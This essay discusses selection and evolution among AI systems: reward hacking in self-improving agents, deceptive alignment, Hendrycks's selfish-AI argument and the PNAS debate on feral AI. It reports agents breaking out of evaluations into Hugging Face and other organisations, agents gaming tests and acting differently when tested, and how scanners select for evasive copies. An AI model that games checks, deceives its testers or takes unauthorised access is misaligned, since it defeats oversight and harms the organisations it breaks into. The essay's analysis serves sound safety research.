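In the original system, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole family lines, because a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task. In *Hyperagents* (2026), an agent can also rewrite the procedure that produces modifications.

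The company Weco AI tried to make selection harder to exploit. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the system selects between agents using hidden scores from other data. Every agent has the same budget, so none can win by using a larger one. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the average hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

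Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on writing code for graphics processors, a task not used in selection. The rate of reward hacking had fallen from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Hidden scores may explain the drop, because an agent gains nothing in selection from a solution that only exploits the visible score. But the result comes from a single run that the company itself evaluated, and 32% is still high.

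Once a search selects on hidden scores, they are part of the fitness function, and a long enough search can exploit their errors too. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested their final agent on four outside benchmarks that had never influenced selection. It matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the instructions for AlphaEvolve, recommends keeping the scoring code where the language model can't see it and checking that the locked parts of a program haven't changed. It also advises users to suspect programs that finish within microseconds, because they have probably stored the answer in advance. These checks take little effort, but they mostly catch exploits someone has already thought of.

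Another approach is to have a second AI agent judge whether each high-scoring program really solves the problem. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) does this and bars suspicious programs from becoming parents, so that an exploit can't spread. The second agent can also make mistakes, and a search that repeatedly has to get past it may find them. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents were instead asked to review their own work, which reduced reward hacking by 17 to 19 points in some cases but increased it in others.

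### The argument from human evolution

A better fitness function would have prevented most of the failures above. Yudkowsky and others, using humans as their main example, argue that even a perfectly accurate criterion may select a system that cares about something else.

Natural selection shaped human brains by a single criterion, how many copies of their genes people left, either directly or through relatives. But people want many different things, such as sweet food, sex, status and the well-being of their children, and they don't want copies of their genes in the same way. In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky attributes these desires to selection on ancestors who could not have understood genetic fitness. An appetite for sex was enough to produce children as long as people had no reliable contraception.

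Contraception separated sex from reproduction, and people kept the desire for sex while having fewer children. Learning about evolution doesn't change this. A man who wanted to maximise his genetic fitness would be eager to donate to a sperm bank, but few men are. Yudkowsky concludes in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system on even an exact and simple criterion doesn't by itself make the system pursue that criterion.

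Hubinger and colleagues (2019) give a more general version of the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training is a search for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. The score depends only on behaviour, so goals that lead to the same behaviour on every training example score equally well. The difference appears only when the network encounters a situation in which those goals conflict.

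In a similar case from 2022, Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the network often ran past it to the end. The reward had been accurate throughout training, but the network could earn it either by learning to get the coin or by learning to go right. The network may not have had a goal in any rich sense, but its behaviour was consistent with the goal of going right.

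Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more serious possibility, in which a system that understands training behaves well to avoid modification, then pursues different aims once it is in use. Even blind selection led Ofria's programs to behave differently in tests than in normal conditions. A system that can plan might do the same without many generations of selection.

### Whether gradient descent resembles genetic selection

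Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in several essays, including *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), that the comparison with human evolution is misleading. Gradient descent directly adjusts the parameters that determine a network's behaviour, but evolution didn't adjust the connections in anyone's brain. A human genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome can specify only a rough layout, some rules for learning and some basic rewards and punishments. Each person's brain then learns from experience.

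Pope therefore thinks that learning within one person's lifetime is the better comparison. On this view, modern people have grown up with different experiences from their ancestors, which is more like training a new network on different data than putting an ancestral brain into a new environment. We can learn little from their behaviour about how one trained network will act when its circumstances change.

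Pope also disputes an argument, associated with the AI researcher Nate Soares, that human abilities suddenly outgrew the aims evolution had given us, and that AI might go through a similar "sharp left turn". Pope attributes the rapid growth of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they had learned and build on it, whereas earlier animals lost most of what they had learned when they died. AI developers already train each new model on a vast store of accumulated knowledge, so he sees no reason to expect the same sudden jump.

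Pope is right that these differences make human history weak evidence about how far an AI system's aims will stray. But more precise updates don't resolve the ambiguity that Hubinger and colleagues describe. If two networks behave identically on all the training data, nothing in that data favours the one with the intended aim. Langosco and colleagues trained their network by gradient descent, and it still learned to move to the right.

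Unlike natural selection, developers can notice the ambiguity and change the training data. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in a small percentage of training levels, the network missed it much less often. This remedy works only for ambiguities that somebody has noticed or that varied data happens to expose.

### Whether humans are a failure of selection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, draws the opposite lesson from human evolution in *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023). He judges by the outcome, which is more than 8 billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Measured by gene copies, the human brain has been a huge success, even though people don't consciously try to maximise copies of their genes. Our desires kept producing descendants even after we invented farming, cities and modern medicine, so a rough match between our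 aims and the criterion for selection may be good enough.

Human population growth is a fair reply to the claim that human desires have defeated natural selection. The population was about 3 billion when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960, and it has more than doubled since. But birth rates have fallen sharply over the same period. According to the United Nations' 2024 projections, more than half of all countries have fewer than the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population stable. At 1.5 births per woman, each generation is about 71% as large as the last, and ten generations later a generation is about 3% of the original size.

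Selection would probably interrupt such a decline by favouring people who still want large families, but slowly. If 1% of people carry a heritable inclination that gives them 10% more children, half the population will have it after about 48 generations, or roughly 1,200 years. Technology can therefore separate people's aims from reproductive success much faster than selection can realign them.

In 2023 the writer Kaj Sotala objected to the idea that natural selection was trying to make humans care about fitness. In his view, fitness measures how strongly selection acts on a trait and is not a target, which fits the earlier account of selection as a process with no distant goal. If he is right, neither contraception nor a population of 8 billion shows whether humans have met evolution's goal, because there is no such goal. AI developers do have goals for their networks, so they can test directly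 whether a trained network pursues them, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin.

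## Selection among AI systems that can copy themselves

In the computer searches described so far, people chose the fitness function. If programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time, nobody has to choose one. Any heritable change that causes a program to leave more copies spreads, whether or not it is useful to people.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray described the best-known experiment of this kind in 1991. He put a single program of 80 instructions into the memory of his simulated computer, Tierra. The program measured its own length, reserved a free space of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Ray set no goal for the programs. Tierra gave each one turns on the processor and introduced occasional random errors. When memory filled up, it deleted mainly the oldest programs and those that had made mistakes.

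Programs of about 45 instructions soon appeared that had lost the code for copying themselves. Tierra let programs run one another's code, and these parasites used their neighbours' copying code. A parasite was little more than half as long as its host, so it could reproduce faster, but only near a host. When parasites grew too common, hosts became scarce and the parasites declined, another case of frequency dependence. Some hosts evolved resistance. Others became hyper-parasites, which took over the processor time of parasites that ran their copying code and used it to copy themselves.

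As adaptivesoftware notes in *The artificial life lesson*, the parasites differ from Sims's falling creatures because Tierra had no specified goal to get wrong. The parasites also show that exploiting others requires no intelligence. But Tierra's programs never became much more complex than their ancestor, and many of the successful ones were shorter.

Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, whereas Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs that mutated and interacted in pairs. Richards let programs interact more often if they correctly calculated a polynomial, and self-copying and calculation evolved together. When Richards added "metabolic" constraints, programs were more likely to evolve a conditional stop. This ended their run early during the polynomial test, but they skipped it during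 interactions, when they copied themselves. Like Ofria's programs, they behaved differently when tested, though no one had selected for this.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armies will produce AI systems that spread at people's expense. The argument has four premises:

1. Natural selection acts on AI systems.
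2. Competition weakens people's control over which systems spread.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour.
4. The conditions under which cooperation evolves in nature won't protect people from AI systems.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future. If only some developers built unselfish systems, selfish ones would outcompete them.

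The first premise, that AI systems meet the usual conditions for natural selection, is the easiest to accept. AI systems differ because companies and armies adapt them to different tasks. New versions resemble old ones because even a developer who trains a system from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Some systems also spread more widely than others.

For the second premise, Hendrycks imagines companies that at first check their AI systems' decisions, then stop because checking takes time and rarely finds a mistake. Competitors have to do the same or fall behind. He sees a similar trend in AI research, which moved from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand. He accepts that global coordination could prevent such competition.

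*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines the "selfish" traits of the third premise as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. The word doesn't imply a conscious motive. For example, a system that only has to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one ordered never to break it, so it may earn more for its owner. Similarly, people are more likely to keep a system that would be inconvenient to switch off.

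The fourth premise is about exceptions. Animals often help relatives, or others that may return the favour. But AI systems are not related to us, and Hendrycks expects that highly capable systems would eventually need little from us.

The argument's weak point is the step from the first premise to the third. In Hendrycks's own example of evolution outside biology, Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely because it was faster and worked on more websites, so selection favoured the browser that served its users better. He lists both real usefulness and the mere appearance of usefulness among the traits that spread. Which trait spreads more depends on how well users can tell the difference, which the minimal conditions for selection don't specify.

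### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a broader version of this objection. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but argue that dog breeding does too, and many breeds are gentle and obedient because people didn't breed from aggressive dogs. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

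Under one definition, animals are domesticated if people control which of them breed, and feral if they regain that control. House cats are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates. Current AI systems are domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. AI development is less Darwinian than biological evolution because engineers choose changes with some understanding of their effects, make large changes in one step and copy ideas between lineages. Intelligent selectors matter even more than intelligent designers, because they determine what selection favours.

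Domesticated AI systems could still be very dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently. The danger from such systems would reflect the traits people had selected.

An intelligent system might pretend to be docile so that people keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness Hendrycks's argument was meant to explain. Their reply is fair, but it does not make such a system unlikely, because training can produce aims that differ from the training criterion for other reasons. They acknowledge this possibility and set it aside as a different kind of risk.

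Boudry and Friederich would therefore share most of Hendrycks's fears if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in PNAS that this condition may soon hold. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Tierra is an example of the ecosystem scenario, though it is confined to a simulated computer.

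Müller and colleagues think current research is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and they give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that this is breeding, because people chose the benchmarks that decided which of its agents had offspring. He is right, but some of those agents defeated a test meant to detect cheating, so choosing the benchmarks did not give people full control over the result.

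A system can be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. It adds that AI systems and people share resources, so an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert some that people need, but it doesn't estimate how quickly this would happen.

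### Why AI evolution could be faster

Müller and colleagues give three reasons why AI evolution could outpace biology. The first is that AI systems can inherit acquired traits, such as notes, code or changed parameters, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms he developed at work. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes an experiment in which copies of a small model read notes from earlier copies. Their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Natural selection would rarely achieve much in five generations, but the experiment did not need selection because each generation could learn from the last.

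AI systems can also direct their variation by working out what to change, as language models already do in programs such as AlphaEvolve. They can also borrow working parts, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria exchanging resistance genes. On this view, a language model could predict which function it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that provides that function.

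These abilities are also among the reasons Boudry and Friederich give for calling AI development *less* Darwinian. Both descriptions can be right, because a lineage that plans its own changes relies less on blind selection and can adapt faster for that reason. Safety depends on whether the changes help the lineage spread against people's wishes. Boudry and Friederich suggest that such systems might steer their own evolution by explicit criteria, but people might not like those criteria.

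### Resistance to control

Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI systems to become resistant to control, as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. Any control measure that isn't completely effective selects for systems that can get around it.

Suppose there are 10,000 unwanted copies of a program, and one has a heritable change that hides it from a scanner. The scanner removes 99.9% of the others, leaving about ten, so the hidden type's share rises from 0.01% to 9%. If the population grows back to 10,000 and the scan is repeated, about 99% of the survivors are hidden.

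Control of self-copying AI systems can succeed without being perfect. The population can grow if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. If the average is 0.5, then 1,000 initial copies make 500 more, those make 250, and so on, for a total of 1,000 new copies before the population dies out. If each new copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of acquiring a way to hide, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. With an average of 0.9, there are 9,000 new copies and the chance is about 9%. Fast removal therefore leaves few chances for a successful variant to arise, though directed changes could make such variants far more common than this example assumes.

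Müller and colleagues want people to have central control over the reproduction of AI systems, which the press release says must be "absolute and complete". They also propose treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures to disfavour deception and loss of control. Complete control is a sensible aim for experiments with self-copying agents, but it is hard to see how anyone could achieve it for models that anyone can already download and copy.

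### Whether breeding keeps AI under control

Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication is a reassuring comparison, even in the breeder scenario. People bred cattle for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait made the organism harder to control. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control.

Boudry answers that chess computers became much better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that ability in one field does not produce a desire for power. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas the AI systems in question can write code and use computers. The better they are at this, the more damage a mistaken aim can do. The comparison with cattle is also incomplete, because developers can select for controllability as well as ability.

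Control is also divided among many people. When a company releases a model's parameters, users can copy and change it, and they may select variants that hold people's attention or evade filters. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares it with the thousands of farmers who produced medieval crop varieties, often without a plan. He adds that breeders with different tastes are less likely to produce a single selfish type. His comparison seems accurate, since people still do the selecting. But a harmful variant that no one can recall does much the same harm whether or not the selection was blind.

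The two sides disagree about deception for similar reasons. Boudry attributes apparent deception in language models to their training on human writing, which leads them to continue a story about a rogue AI in a fitting way. He also points out that companies retrain models that deceive, so deception reduces fitness. This holds only for deception that companies detect. A model that misleads its testers undetected may pass, and its developers may then build the next version from it. Selection against detected deception can therefore favour deception that is harder to detect.

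### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his objections into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral* (PNAS, 2026). He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but said the claim that it was near was overstated. He had made a similar case that May in a Quillette essay, *Why AI is not about to go feral*.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

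They also argue that breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their phenotype, that is, by how they behave in tests. This can miss rare failures. A system that fails catastrophically once in a million uses has a 99.9% chance of passing 1,000 tests, but would fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses. They say deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or was trained, and that this leverage could help the systems gain the ability to replicate.

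Boudry continues the argument online in *What Does AI Want?* He grants the point about phenotypes but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics. He criticises the precautionary principle for ignoring the harm that caution can cause. His example is the decision by several countries to suspend AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine over rare blood clots, although, he says, COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine. He accepts that a narrower principle against irreversible catastrophes may be reasonable.

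Boudry also argues that a deceptive language model has no interests of its own, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. This claim is too strong if the people it deceives decide whether to release it.

Müller and colleagues drew a comparison with COVID-19, asking whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which no AI system has. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. The comparison gives little evidence about how close AI systems are to evolving in the wild.

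### Measurable thresholds

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also published in PNAS, say the distinction between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to use in regulation until someone can measure it. They propose checking every AI system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools, code or parameters persist in later versions.
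- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting or merging.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, market success or evasion of control.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through browsers or cloud computers.

Developers of powerful agents would have to keep records of where each variant's prompts, memories and parameters came from. They could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and if its variants carried digital signatures that the developer could revoke. They would also have to test whether the agent still shuts down correctly in unfamiliar conditions.

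This is more practical than a general demand for complete control. Many ordinary products already have some of the five properties, such as memory and a browser, so the concern is mainly their combination. Rana and Singh's thresholds are mostly prohibitions and give no numbers. The average number of new copies per copy would be useful to add because it shows whether a population can grow. However, regulators could estimate it only in contained experiments, and conditions on the internet may differ.

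### Evidence from tests and incidents

Müller and colleagues think the threat is near partly because AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that some models can copy themselves to other computers without human help in simplified tests, but that small models still struggle to complete the whole process. Evolution also requires copies to pass on differences that affect how well they spread.

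In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation went outside the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Digital Trends treats the notes the agents left for one another as a precedent for the inheritance seen in the experiment with small models.

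The notes could carry information from one agent to the next, which is a weak form of inheritance. But selection would also require that agents with useful notes produce more successors than other agents, and that those successors inherit the notes. The agents were running as part of an OpenAI evaluation, so their large number is not evidence that any of them had reproduced. A reader responding to Boudry's second essay described the attack as functional self-preservation and replication. The attack did show agents working together against people's wishes, which is unexpected if AI systems are as passive as Boudry describes, but the agents could have learned to do this in training.

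Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained access to three organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Such a break-in counts as reproduction only if the model leaves a working copy of itself behind, and evolution occurs only if those copies differ in how well they spread.

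### What computer viruses suggest

Computer viruses and worms have been copying themselves since the 1980s. Boudry calls them a natural experiment that has lasted for decades without bringing down the internet. Defenders usually find a new virus and update their software long before it reaches every computer. Boudry expects a similar arms race with feral AI systems, in which obedient systems would help hunt the feral ones.

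The comparison is useful but limited, because most computer viruses, as Boudry and Friederich note, copy without mutation or recombination. Some change the appearance of their code to evade scanners, but what they do usually stays the same, and new abilities come mainly from human authors. In 2016, for instance, the Mirai worm spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers, many of which still had factory passwords. Its author published the code, and other people wrote new versions.

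| System | What makes the copies | Source of heritable changes | What decides which variants spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | The programs | Random errors | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A search that people run | Agents rewriting their own code | Benchmarks that people chose |
| Openly released models | Users | Users' training and merging | Users' preferences |
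| Typical computer worm | The worm | New versions by human authors | Success at infecting computers and avoiding removal |
| Agents in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's evaluation | Notes, in a weak sense | No selection shown |

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less novel than it seems. An AI worm would still differ from Mirai in an important way, because it could work out how to use an unfamiliar device without its author writing a new version. It would also be much easier to notice, because a model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, whereas a conventional worm may need only a few dozen kilobytes.

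Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. Exceptions include a fungus that people spread around the world, which has probably wiped out dozens of frog species. It can infect many species, so it survives when one of them disappears. AI systems currently depend on people to maintain their computers and power stations, so the usual rule is more relevant to them than the exceptions are. They would depend on people less if machines took over that work.

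### Agreement and open questions

All sides accept that AI development can meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, that unsupervised competition among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous, and that people can breed harmful systems. Boudry supports the proposal by Müller and colleagues to ban the release of self-replicating agents, so the dispute about timing does not affect their support for this ban.

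Nobody has yet established the facts that determine whether an ecosystem scenario is close. These include whether an AI system on the open internet could make, on average, more than one lasting copy of itself before defenders removed it, whether its copies would inherit changes that helped them spread, and how often such changes would occur. Lineage records could provide evidence on inheritance before any system escapes.

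How dangerous the breeder scenario is depends on whether developers and users reward controllability. Boudry cites rising scores on alignment tests as a sign that they do. Those scores would be better evidence if they predicted how systems behave in situations that don't look like tests.

How much regulation to adopt before these facts are known depends partly on values. A ban on releasing self-copying agents would do little harm, since few legitimate products need to spread without permission. Central control over every copy of every model would do far more harm, because it would also end the open release of models that many people use. It therefore needs stronger evidence to justify it.
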